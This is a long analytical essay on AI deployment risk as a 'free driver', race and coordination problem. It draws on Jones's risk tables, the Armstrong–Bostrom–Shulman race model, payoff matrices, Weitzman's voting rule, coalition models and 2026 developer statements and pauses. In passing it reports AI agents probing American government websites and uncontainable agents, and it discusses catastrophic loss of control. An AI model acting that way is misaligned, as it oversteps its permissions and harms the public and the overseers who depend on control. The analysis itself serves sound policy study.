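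| γ | 10% growth, 100-year lives | 10% growth, 200-year lives | Infinite wealth, 100-year lives | Infinite wealth, 200-year lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Longer lives make such a difference because an extra year of life does not lose its value the way extra consumption does. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer and heart disease could therefore accept several times as much risk as someone who expects it only to make people richer. These two people would disagree about the facts, and evidence about medical research might settle their disagreement.

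Evidence would not settle a disagreement about how much future generations matter. Jones tries a much lower discount rate for the case of infinite wealth with γ at 2. This reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI does not lengthen lives, because a longer future is at stake. If AI doubles life expectancy, the lower rate raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because so many future people would benefit.

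Jones does not recommend any of these percentages. His planner regards a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, but many people would consider extinction far worse. He also leaves out safety research and the option of waiting until the risk falls. If waiting would make AI safer, a risk below the limit in the table might still not be worth taking today.

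### Three developers

Suppose a developer is about to deploy a system that everyone else thinks has a 10 per cent chance of killing all humans. How the others could change the developer's mind depends on why it is going ahead.

The developer might put the risk at only 1 per cent. If it would accept no more than 4.9 per cent, like the planner with γ at 2, it would stop once the others convinced it that they were right. If the developer is mistaken, this is the situation that Bostrom and colleagues describe. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* calls this kind of accident "unrecognized misalignment", meaning that the developers do not realise that their AI has the wrong aims.

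A developer's low estimate of risk may reflect self-interest rather than an honest mistake. In the model of the curse, errors are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, but a company with billions of dollars at stake has a reason to believe a low estimate. Developers may also be unusually optimistic to begin with. Bostrom and colleagues point out that actors who think a step is a bad idea may never acquire the ability to take it, and people who expect AI to kill everyone have less reason to start an AI company.

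Alternatively, the developer might agree that the risk is 10 per cent and accept it because it expects AI to double everyone's life expectancy. The others might expect the same benefit but accept a risk of only 1 per cent, because they think extinction is much worse than individual deaths. More evidence about the system would not resolve this disagreement. The developer would then be a free driver even though it was trying to help everyone, because Weitzman's model requires only that actors want different things. The principle of conformity might still restrain it, since an actor that cares about the common good can let the group decide without changing its own opinion.

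In a third case, the developer's owner expects to keep nearly all the gain. The acceptable risk for everyone else then falls to almost zero, since they would be risking their lives for almost nothing. This seems to be the clearest example of free driving, though the owner would also accept less risk than one might expect, because she would die too. Jones's formula also works for a single person who discounts her own future by 1 per cent a year. With γ at 2, an owner with average consumption would accept a risk of up to 7.1 per cent in return for infinite wealth. If she already consumed ten times the average, she would accept only 0.7 per cent, because she would have less to gain from more money.

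So a rich owner motivated only by money would refuse a 10 per cent risk but accept a 0.5 per cent risk. For 8 billion people, the smaller risk is equivalent to an average of 40 million deaths, and the benefit would go almost entirely to her. Private gain can therefore better explain why a developer would impose a small risk on everyone than why one would impose a large risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly concludes that countries may find it in their own interest to pause once the risk of catastrophe is high enough.

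If wealthy owners go ahead despite believing the risk is 10 per cent, they probably care about something besides consumption, such as power or a much longer life. Alternatively, their γ may be close to 1, or they may think a rival would build the system anyway.

A decision to deploy is not enough to show which of these developers made it. Estimates of the risk vary enough that people with the same values can disagree about deploying, and the limits in Jones's table vary enough that people with the same estimates can too. A developer would give better evidence by saying in advance which test results would make it stop, and then stopping when it got them. A developer that kept going after accepting the others' estimate would be closer to a free driver, unless it was responding to a rival.

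### When the danger is sudden

AI could fit Weitzman's description of losses that grow with distance from an ideal point if the danger grew gradually. In a simpler version of Jones's model, each year of using AI raises consumption by about 10 per cent and adds a 1 per cent risk of extinction, a figure Jones says he made up. The ideal length of time to use AI is then 40 years if γ is 1, 4.5 years if γ is 2, and 2.4 years if γ is 3.

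If a person whose γ is 1 decided for everyone, consumption would rise 55-fold, but humanity would face a one in three chance of extinction. Someone whose γ is 2 would then have an expected welfare of 4.68 for each year of life, compared with 6.08 at her own ideal point and 6 if nobody used AI. Relative to her ideal point, she would lose about 17 times as much welfare from the free driver's choice as from a ban.

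Weitzman's description fails if most of the danger comes in a single step. Suppose that a modest AI system and a powerful one each have a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, because people could lose control of either. The modest system would bring a benefit of 2 if it worked and the powerful one a benefit of 10. A supporter of AI thinks a catastrophe would cost 30, while an opponent thinks it would cost 60. The expected values are:

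| | No system | Modest system | Powerful system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 0 | −4.4 | 2 |
| Opponent | 0 | −10.4 | −4 |

The supporter prefers the powerful system and the opponent prefers no system, but both like the modest system least. Moving from no system to a modest one is a step towards the supporter's ideal point, but it leaves the supporter worse off because it brings all the danger and little of the benefit. Compromising on the modest system would therefore be worse for both than letting either one decide.

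In theory, uncertainty can make the danger gradual again. If people could lose control at any point between the modest system and the powerful one, and nobody knows where, each improvement adds a little to the risk. Preferences might then have a single peak, as Weitzman assumed, but not if everyone expected one particular step, such as letting an AI system redesign itself, to carry most of the danger.

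A sudden danger also makes it harder to learn from experience. A country that cooled the planet too much would see some of the damage and could cut back. A developer that took a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe would avoid it four times out of five, and might conclude that its critics had been wrong. If an observer initially thinks the risk of each deployment is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 20 per cent, one safe deployment should lower the probability of the higher figure only from 50 to 45 per cent.

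## Racing and free riding as rival explanations of risky AI deployment

A developer may deploy a system it considers dangerous even though it would rather nobody did. It may be free riding, reasoning that its own caution would be expensive and would mostly benefit others. Or it may be racing, expecting a rival to deploy first if it waits. In either case, the developer would welcome an agreement that reliably stopped everyone, whereas a free driver would be worse off under one.

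### Leaving safety to others

In March 2023, thousands of researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, for at least six months. The philosopher Juvshik, in *AI exemplifies the ‘free rider’ problem*, argued that goodwill would not be enough. He compared safe AI to a city subway, which everyone wants but each passenger would rather not pay for. A company that paused would lose time and money, while companies that carried on would get ahead and still share the benefits of safer AI. Juvshik concluded that governments would have to enforce any pause, with fines or by shutting experiments down. Nobody enforced the pause the letter asked for, and *What’s Happening Now*, an unsigned commentary, finds that the letter had essentially no effect on the pace of development.

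The free-riding account is strongest when it covers research as well as restraint. Suppose a method for detecting deception in AI models would cost $100 million to develop and would save each of ten companies $60 million in accidents. The method is worth $600 million to the companies together, but none of them will pay for it alone if the others can copy it, even if no company cares about being first. The shortfall is larger if the method also protects the public.

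Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks developers get some of this money back. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract good staff. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. This would reduce free riding on practices that recruits notice and care about. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice just to show that they would fit in, which would mislead the other companies about its importance. Amodei concedes that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

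Free riding is a better explanation for why developers do too little safety work than for why they hurry. A free rider is happy to let someone else go first, and it needs to do less safety work itself when others are more careful. In a race, by contrast, a developer usually becomes more careful when its rivals do, because it can do so without falling behind.

### A race in which precautions cost time

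*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

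A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds. The number e measures enmity between the teams, from 0, where they do not mind who wins, to 1, where they regard a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all have chosen the same safety level. If one team lowers its level by a small amount ε, two things change:

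- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so it gains εse/μ.
- It runs an extra risk ε of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/n, so it loses ε/n.

Teams keep cutting precautions until the gain equals the loss, at

s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. With two teams, full enmity and μ at 1, each team settles on a safety level of one half, and the world faces a 50 per cent risk of disaster.

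Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
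| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity between two teams that don't know anyone's capability removes the danger. Knowing about capabilities increases the danger, which surprised the researchers. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leading team that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. When teams know everyone's capability, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.25 gives a safety level of 0.25, which means a 75 per cent risk.

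The percentages have no empirical basis, since nobody can measure e or μ for real companies. Armstrong and colleagues' model is more useful for understanding motives. In the model, a team with no rivals would take every precaution, and so would teams that did not mind who won, because precautions only slow a team down. Real precautions also cost money and make products less useful, so a real developer might skip some even if it had no competitors. The model shows how a race can produce danger that no team wants, but it leaves out other causes, so we cannot use it to determine whether they account for some of the danger.

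### How the size of a catastrophe can drop out

One might expect developers to slow down if the possible catastrophe is large enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* sets out conditions under which they would not. One developer, the leader, pays a cost I to deploy AGI. With probability π the AGI is safe and worth V, of which the other developer, the follower, gets a share S. With probability 1 − π there is a catastrophe that costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are

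leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The term (1 − π)D appears in both lines because the follower suffers the catastrophe too, so it cancels when a developer compares leading with following. If the winner takes everything (S = 0), leading is better whenever πV > I, however bad the catastrophe would be.

Take a prize of 100, a cost of 10 and a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe:

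| | Catastrophe costs each developer 1,000 | Catastrophe costs each developer 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's payoff | −20 | −920 |
| Follower's payoff | −100 | −1,000 |
| Advantage of leading | 80 | 80 |
| Each developer's payoff if neither deploys | 0 | 0 |

The leader expects to lose in both columns, but it would expect to lose 80 more by following. The paper calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In the first column, the region runs from about 11, above which leading is better than following, to about 122, above which deployment would be worthwhile in its own right. In the second column, the lower limit is the same but the upper limit rises to about 1,122, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which developers deploy at an expected loss.

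The last row shows how much this depends on the assumption that somebody will deploy. Both developers would be better off if neither did, but the model compares leading only with following. A nuclear standoff is different because a side that doesn't strike can expect to survive, so the harm from war still counts against striking. With the same numbers, a first strike would become attractive only above 122, instead of 11.

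The cancellation also requires the risk to be the same regardless of who deploys and when. Suppose that the rival is slightly behind, and that if the first developer waits, the extra time for safety research reduces the risk from 10 to 8 per cent. The follower's payoff in the second column improves from −1,000 to −800, which is better than the leader's −920, so the developer waits. In the first column it improves only to −80, and the developer still deploys first. If waiting reduces the risk even slightly, a large enough catastrophe does deter the developer from deploying first. The paper assumes that safety improves with research time, but it compares leader and follower at the same moment, so it leaves out this benefit of waiting.

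The argument also depends on the assumptions that both developers expect the catastrophe to harm them equally and that the winner gains far more than the loser. If they shared the prize equally, leading would bring no advantage to offset its downsides.

The paper contrasts its result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which developers choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the loss from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. The two models differ more in their assumptions about rivals than in their assumptions about catastrophe. The size of the catastrophe may not affect a developer's choice if it regards its rival's deployment as certain, but it matters a great deal if the developer's own restraint could lead the rival to hold back.

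### Three payoff tables

These possibilities are easier to compare with two developers, A and B, who each deploy or halt. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second, and both get 0 if both halt.

In a race with the form of a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by deploying whatever the other does:

| Race | B halts | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 0, 0 | −4, 2 |
| **A deploys** | 2, −4 | −2, −2 |

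Both deploy and get −2, although both would prefer to halt together. Free riding produces the same order of payoffs for a different reason. The racer that deploys alone gets 2 because it captures the market, while the free rider gets 2 because it benefits from the other's caution without the burden of being cautious itself.

An assurance game differs in one number. A developer that deploys alone now gets −1, perhaps because it thinks the danger outweighs the profit:

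| Assurance game | B halts | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 0, 0 | −4, −1 |
| **A deploys** | −1, −4 | −2, −2 |

Each developer will do what it expects the other to do, so both may halt or both may deploy. With these payoffs, A will halt if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to halt. Being able to check on each other might therefore be enough to end this race. But in the prisoner's dilemma, a developer would halt only if deployment also carried a penalty of more than 2.

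The third table has a free driver, A, and a neighbour, B, that does not want the system at all:

| Free driver | B halts | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| **A deploys** | 2, −4 | 1, −5 |

A deploys and B halts, each regardless of what the other does. A's payoff is 2 and B's is −4. B could not use a promise to halt as leverage over A, because B would halt anyway.

### Would the developer accept a halt that bound everyone?

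The three tables suggest testing which explanation fits a developer by asking whether it would sign a halt that reliably bound all developers. In the race, A would sign because it would get 0 instead of −2. A free rider would sign for the same reason, and so would a player in the assurance game that expected the other to deploy. The free driver would refuse because it would get 0 instead of 2.

A refusal is harder to interpret than an acceptance, because a racer that expects to win may also refuse. Suppose A thinks it has a probability p of deploying alone, for a payoff of 2, and that otherwise B will deploy alone and leave A with −4. A's expected payoff from racing is then 6p − 4, which is more than 0 if p is above two thirds. Unlike a free driver, such a developer would change its mind if it fell behind, but until then it is equally unwilling to stop. A developer that is already behind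 may refuse too, if the halt would make its rivals' lead permanent.

The terms of the halt also matter. A company might accept a six-month pause but reject a permanent ban because it eventually wants the benefits of AI. It would then count as a racer over the next six months and perhaps as a free driver over the next fifty years.

### What the developers said in 2026

Nobody has offered the leading developers a binding halt, so the evidence comes from what they say they would do if offered one and from how they behave without one.

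In February 2026, Anthropic made its policy more openly conditional by dropping a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change, which critics saw as a broken promise, is close to the prediction of Armstrong and colleagues' model that the leading team's precautions depend on the size of its lead. A free driver would have no reason to base its caution on a rival's position.

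In June Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause AI development worldwide. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company said that the leading laboratories would have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed down. One would expect a player in an assurance game to set these conditions.

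The call spread in July, when more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the American government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. It described each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the* reproduces the letter and the endorsements that followed from OpenAI and Anthropic. In an early count there, 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, as had 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of those at Google and its laboratory DeepMind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describing the need to pace AI as "in everyone's interest".

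The letter is good evidence that many people inside these companies believe they are in a race, but weaker evidence that they would accept a halt. Its signatories asked for the means to slow down if necessary, not for an immediate slowdown, and they agreed on little else. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research before capabilities* quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a planned approach to a panic. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted laboratories to design the mechanisms themselves before the government stepped in.

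*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed that companies give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access. Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work while preserving their commercial advantage and the United States' lead.

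In reply, Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A free rider would have let Anthropic bear the inconvenience alone, so this looks more like an assurance game, though admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work. Elon Musk supported Amodei but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not end the race to build such systems or remove any danger from systems still in the laboratory. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed to Meta's own delay of a model, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He seems to doubt that competition prevents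 a company from being careful.

Amodei's second essay, in November, comes closest to answering the question of a binding halt. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. A halt that also bound China would remove the first reason but not the other two. Wanting the benefits would make Anthropic resemble a free driver to anyone who would rather forgo them. The belief that AI can be built safely is an estimate that could be wrong, and the unilateralist's curse begins with such an estimate. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

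So Anthropic appears to pass the test for a slowdown and fail it for an indefinite halt. The most specific evidence is about the use of AI systems to build their successors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier in research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to make everyone, including his American rivals, wait 60 to 90 days, which is at least four times as long as Anthropic waits voluntarily. This difference fits the racing explanation, because a racer would want more restraint when its rivals are bound too, whereas a free driver would want no law at all.

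### What they did without an agreement

In a simple prisoner's dilemma, nobody stops alone, yet several AI developers did in 2026. Altman said that the attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its training. By August so much work had stopped that Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared AI development to a motor race under a caution flag, although he noted that the companies had no formal agreement. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after agents probed American government websites, and would resume only when confident in additional safeguards.

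These pauses are consistent with the race account. They lasted weeks or had no announced end, and OpenAI had strong reasons to stop training agents it could not contain, since another attack could bring lawsuits or new laws. A developer can pause to fix a problem like this while still racing. However, the pauses count against the most extreme version of the suicide region, in which no foreseeable harm would make a developer wait.

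Anthropic's delay in November is harder to explain as a repair, because the company said that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a field where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving the company's models to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were to follow. Smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time. Some of the safety and security work, such as new measures against the theft of model weights, also protected Anthropic's own property.

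Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had supported Amodei's first essay. The releases are consistent with racing, free riding and free driving, but Google may also have considered its models safe enough to release.

Governments have been less willing than companies to discuss slowing down. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The remark suggests that he sees a race, but a country in a race should welcome an enforceable halt unless it expects to win. Trump may well expect to win. Amodei put the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months in most cases, which a confident president might consider enough. Trump may also doubt that any agreement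 could bind China, or want American AI for its own sake, and his remark is consistent with all three explanations. China's *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. A country that is behind might see a halt this way if it kept every country in its current position. Neither response rules out more limited cooperation. The White House later arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised in his second essay.

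### Cheap statements

Developers have reason to call for a slowdown even if they do not mean it. In the race table, if A persuades B to halt and then deploys, A gets 2 instead of −2. Sincere and dishonest developers would therefore both call for a slowdown. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not believe Anthropic's call in June was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

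Other critics think the companies may be sincere but self-interested. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei proposed to slow the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic later raised $81.3 billion on 19 November, eleven days before the second essay. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that rules for frontier developers would let the incumbents write the law and shut out newcomers. Albergotti (2026) suggests in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that a race to build the biggest models may not be the best way to sell them.

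These objections hurt the companies' reputation for public spirit more than they weaken the race account. A company that supports a binding limit because it would protect its lead would still obey the limit, so it would not be a free driver. But self-interested support may not last. A leader that wanted to freeze the ranking in 2026 might oppose the same rule in 2027 if it had fallen to third place.

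The critics are right that endorsing the July letter is weak evidence, since the letter committed the companies to nothing. Outside evaluators and a six-week delay are better evidence because a company gives something up by accepting them. A company would give stronger evidence by supporting a particular law, with penalties and inspections, that would hurt it more than its rivals. Amodei's waiting period might qualify if Anthropic depends more heavily than others on AI to build its models, but until Congress is close to passing such a law, a company risks almost nothing by supporting it.

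On this record, racing explains better than free driving why the leading companies were reluctant to slow down alone. They made their caution depend on what rivals did, and Anthropic asked for rules stricter than those it followed voluntarily. It is much less clear whether any of them would give up advanced AI altogether if everyone else did.

### Is free driving just free riding under another name?

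An economist could object that the distinction is a matter of wording, since too much danger and too little safety can be the same outcome. On this view, a developer that deploys recklessly is free riding on everyone else's restraint, and a second term is unnecessary.

The relabelling is logically possible, but it hides the cause of the problem. Restraint follows something close to Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule where one reckless developer can endanger everyone, because the least careful developer largely determines how safe everyone is. Free riding is relatively mild under that rule, because landowners who neglect their part of a shared sea wall flood their own fields too. Protection falls seriously short if one landowner does not mind the water, or even wants it for growing rice. The shortfall then comes from a difference in what people want, which is what the term "free driver" describes.

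The distinction also affects which actors a solution must involve. Supplying a public good takes contributions from many actors, and a few refusals may not matter much. Ending a race requires the participation of every developer that could plausibly win. Stopping a free driver requires changing only that actor's behavior, and agreements among the others achieve very little, as in the earlier example of one reckless developer among five.

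Sharing the cost of safety helps in only some of these cases. The ten companies that each stood to save $60 million from the new method could split its $100 million cost and each come out $50 million ahead. Two racers both gain 2 from an enforced halt, so neither needs to pay the other, but both need to trust that the halt will hold. The free driver loses 2 by halting, and the expense of safety work was not its reason for deploying. An offer to pay for its testing would make the system somewhat safer if it accepted, but would give it no reason to stop.

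## Voting rules, coalitions and bans

If most countries agree on how much to cool the planet but the free driver stays out of the agreement, the free driver still sets the level. A collective rule therefore has to both pick a good level and bind an actor that would prefer a different one. Binding that actor has proved much harder than picking the level.

### Weitzman's supermajority

Weitzman proposed that the world vote on the level of geoengineering, with more votes required to raise it than to lower it. An increase needs at least a share λ of the votes and a decrease at least 1 − λ, where λ is the weight his model gives to a unit of excess. According to his theorem, the levels that no such vote would change are exactly those that minimize the world's total losses.

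For example, if λ is 3/4, three people who want another unit balance one who already has enough, so the rule requires a three-to-one majority.

The five equal nations from the earlier example, with ideal points of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 10, would vote like this:

| Proposal | Nations in favour | Share of votes | Share needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise from 0 to 1 | 1, 2, 4 and 10 | 4/5 | 3/4 | Passes |
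| Raise from 1 to 2 | 2, 4 and 10 | 3/5 | 3/4 | Fails |
| Lower from 1 to 0 | 0 | 1/5 | 1/4 | Fails |
| Lower from 10 to 1 | 0, 1, 2 and 4 | 4/5 | 1/4 | Passes |

The level settles at 1, where the total loss is smallest. Under simple majority rule, the nations would raise it to 2, and their total loss would rise from 4.0 to 4.75.

No nation can get a level it prefers by lying about what it wants. The ideal point a quarter of the way up the ranking sets the level, so the nation that wants 10 gains nothing by demanding 50. Under an average of all demands, that exaggeration would raise the level from 3.4 to 11.4. The chosen level can also change as the climate does. If warming moved the ideal points to 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, the same rule would select 7.

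A vote, however, does not account for how much each voter has at stake. Suppose again that the nation with the ideal point of 10 has failing harvests and loses 4 for each unit of shortfall. The best level for the world is then 10, but the other nations would still hold it at 1. The total loss would be 37.75 under the voting rule and 24.75 under free driving. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that a unit of shortfall hurts everyone equally. A nation in this position also has the strongest reason to ignore the vote.

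### Why would a free driver join?

Weitzman based a proposal on the theorem, which he called naive. A permanent assembly would decide on cooling, with votes in proportion to population and λ set at 3/4. An executive body would carry out the decisions and penalise countries that disobeyed, and a court would settle disputes.

With those weights, India and China, which have about 35 per cent of the world's people, could together block any increase or force any decrease. The United States would have about 4 per cent of the votes, although it is one of the two states that could plausibly cool the planet against strong opposition. Giving each country one vote would not help. Biermann, Oomen and colleagues (2022), in *Solar geoengineering*, doubt that the United States or Russia would accept that system, and see no alternative that every country would accept.

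Weitzman thought an agreement on cooling might still be "ever-so-slightly easier" to reach than one on emissions, because there would be no large cost to divide. But countries that end up with more cooling than they want may ask for compensation, and governments would then argue about money, as they do over emissions.

Weitzman leaves a larger gap on participation. He asked why a country would accept a limit on its sovereignty and replied that he did "not have a good answer". Finus and Furini (2022) make the same criticism and add that he does not say what could be done about countries that refuse to join the majority. In the five-nation example, the four nations with lower ideal points each gain 3.75 to 6.75 per citizen when voting replaces free driving. The nation that wants a level of 10 loses 2.25 per citizen, and if it stays out while the other four sign, the level is still 10.

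In a footnote, Weitzman suggests settling the rules at a convention held well before anyone is ready to act, when countries might not yet know which of them will want the most. A country that thought it equally likely to end up in any of the five positions would expect a loss of 4.95 under free driving and 0.8 under the vote, so it would sign. But it may change its mind about the treaty once it learns its position.

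Letting a quarter of the voters lower the level could also become dangerous. Weitzman's model doesn't include time, so the only harm from a cut is the resulting shortfall. If a real assembly suddenly cut a large programme after thirty years, it would cause termination shock, so the assembly would need a second rule limiting how fast the level could fall.

### What an AI assembly would vote on

A vote on AI would need a number that people could raise or lower. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers one candidate, a limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. The parties could raise the limit in steps as they became more confident, and a high enough limit would amount to no agreement.

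The limit restricts computing power, which is only one ingredient of dangerous AI. Finke expects AI to keep improving under a fixed limit, because developers would still find better algorithms and training data. Suppose better algorithms let developers get the same performance each year from a third of the computing power needed the year before. After five years, the limit would allow systems that would have needed 243 times the permitted computing power at the start. Voters would have to keep lowering the limit to prevent permitted systems from becoming more capable. Weitzman's rule would suit them quite well, since a quarter of the votes is enough to lower the limit.

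Lowering the limit would do nothing, though, about models that developers have already trained, including any whose weights are public.

The theorem also requires each voter to have one favourite level and to like other levels less the further they are from it. As an earlier example showed, this may fail when most of the danger comes in a single step. Suppose that three equal groups of voters rank the options like this:

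| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Powerful system | No system | Modest system |
| Group B | No system | Modest system | Powerful system |
| Group C | Modest system | Powerful system | No system |

Under majority rule, a powerful system beats no system, no system beats a modest one, and a modest one beats a powerful one, each by two votes to one, so the assembly could keep changing its choice forever. Weitzman's thresholds would prevent this, because no increase gets three quarters of the votes and any one group can force a decrease that it wants. The world would stay with no system. But the proof that the result is the best one no longer applies, so the rule would merely favour caution.

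It is also unclear who should vote. Finke imagines that China and the members of NATO sign the agreement. If they voted by population, China would have nearly 60 per cent of the votes and the United States about 14 per cent, too few to block anything. If each state had one vote, the 32 NATO members could raise the limit over China's objection whenever they agreed. Of the two leading AI powers, the United States would reject the first system and China the second. More than two thirds of the world's people would have no vote under either system, although an AI that escaped human control would endanger them just as much.

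Finke's own proposal avoids voting weights by requiring the parties to agree, and mentions a smaller group of decisive parties as a fallback.

### Coalitions that gain by shutting others out

Countries that want cooling could also bypass the assembly and act as a group. In *Strategic incentives for climate geoengineering coalitions to exclude broad participation*, Ricke, Caldeira and Moreno-Cruz (2013) accept the sceptics' point that a single small country could not sustain a programme that harmed major powers, but argue that a sufficiently powerful coalition might.

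In a "global thermostat setting game" based on climate model results for 22 regions, a coalition with enough power chooses the level of solar geoengineering that suits its own members. Regions do best in this game by forming the smallest coalition that is strong enough to deploy. The winning coalition had seven regions when power depended on population and six when it depended on economic output.

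The five-nation example shows why. Suppose that a coalition needs a certain number of nations to be strong enough, and that it then picks the level with the smallest total loss for its members, with λ still at 3/4:

| Nations needed | Who joins | Level | Total loss for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 24.75 |
| 2 | 4 and 10 | 4 | 8.25 |
| 3 | 2, 4 and 10 | 2 | 4.75 |
| 5 | All | 1 | 4.0 |

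A free driver is a coalition of one. The more partners a country needs, the closer the deployment level comes to the optimum, because the coalition has to satisfy countries that want less. A coalition of three removes most of the harm, though a ban, with a total loss of 4.25, would still be slightly better.

The two nations outside the coalition of three would like to join because their votes would lower the level, but the members would like to keep them out. Admitting both would lower the level to 1 and leave each member 0.25 worse off. The Carnegie Institution's press release *Geoengineering by coalition* (2013) describes this as the reverse of the usual problem with emissions treaties, where members want more countries to join and outsiders prefer to benefit without contributing. Caldeira's personal view, separate from the technical result, was that coalitions should stay open to everyone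 who wants a voice.

Much depends on how strong a coalition has to be, which nobody knows. Pezzoli, Emmerling and Tavoni (2023), in *SRM on the table*, also assume that a coalition needs some minimum share of global political or economic power. In a newer model, Andreoni considers only coalitions of up to four countries, each coalition including at least one of the United States, China, India and Brazil. Running the models cannot confirm these political assumptions. If either superpower could stop a programme it disliked, a coalition would need each of them to join or consent.

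### Open and closed coalitions in AI

Whether an AI coalition would shut others out depends on its purpose. A coalition to slow AI down has reason to add members, as an emissions treaty does, because an outsider that keeps developing AI at full speed can overtake the members. Amodei's plan, for example, ends with a global agreement. Finke likewise expects the signatories to press other states to join.

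A coalition that builds AI together has the opposite incentive. Each new member wants a say in what the system does and a share of what it earns, so the founders may prefer a small club, as in the thermostat game. Finke discusses making a single global AI project a condition for relaxing the limits on everyone else. Such a project would end the race among its members, but it would require perhaps unprecedented cooperation and might become more powerful than some of the states that created it. If the treaty required a particular state to join the project, that state could keep the limits in force by staying out.

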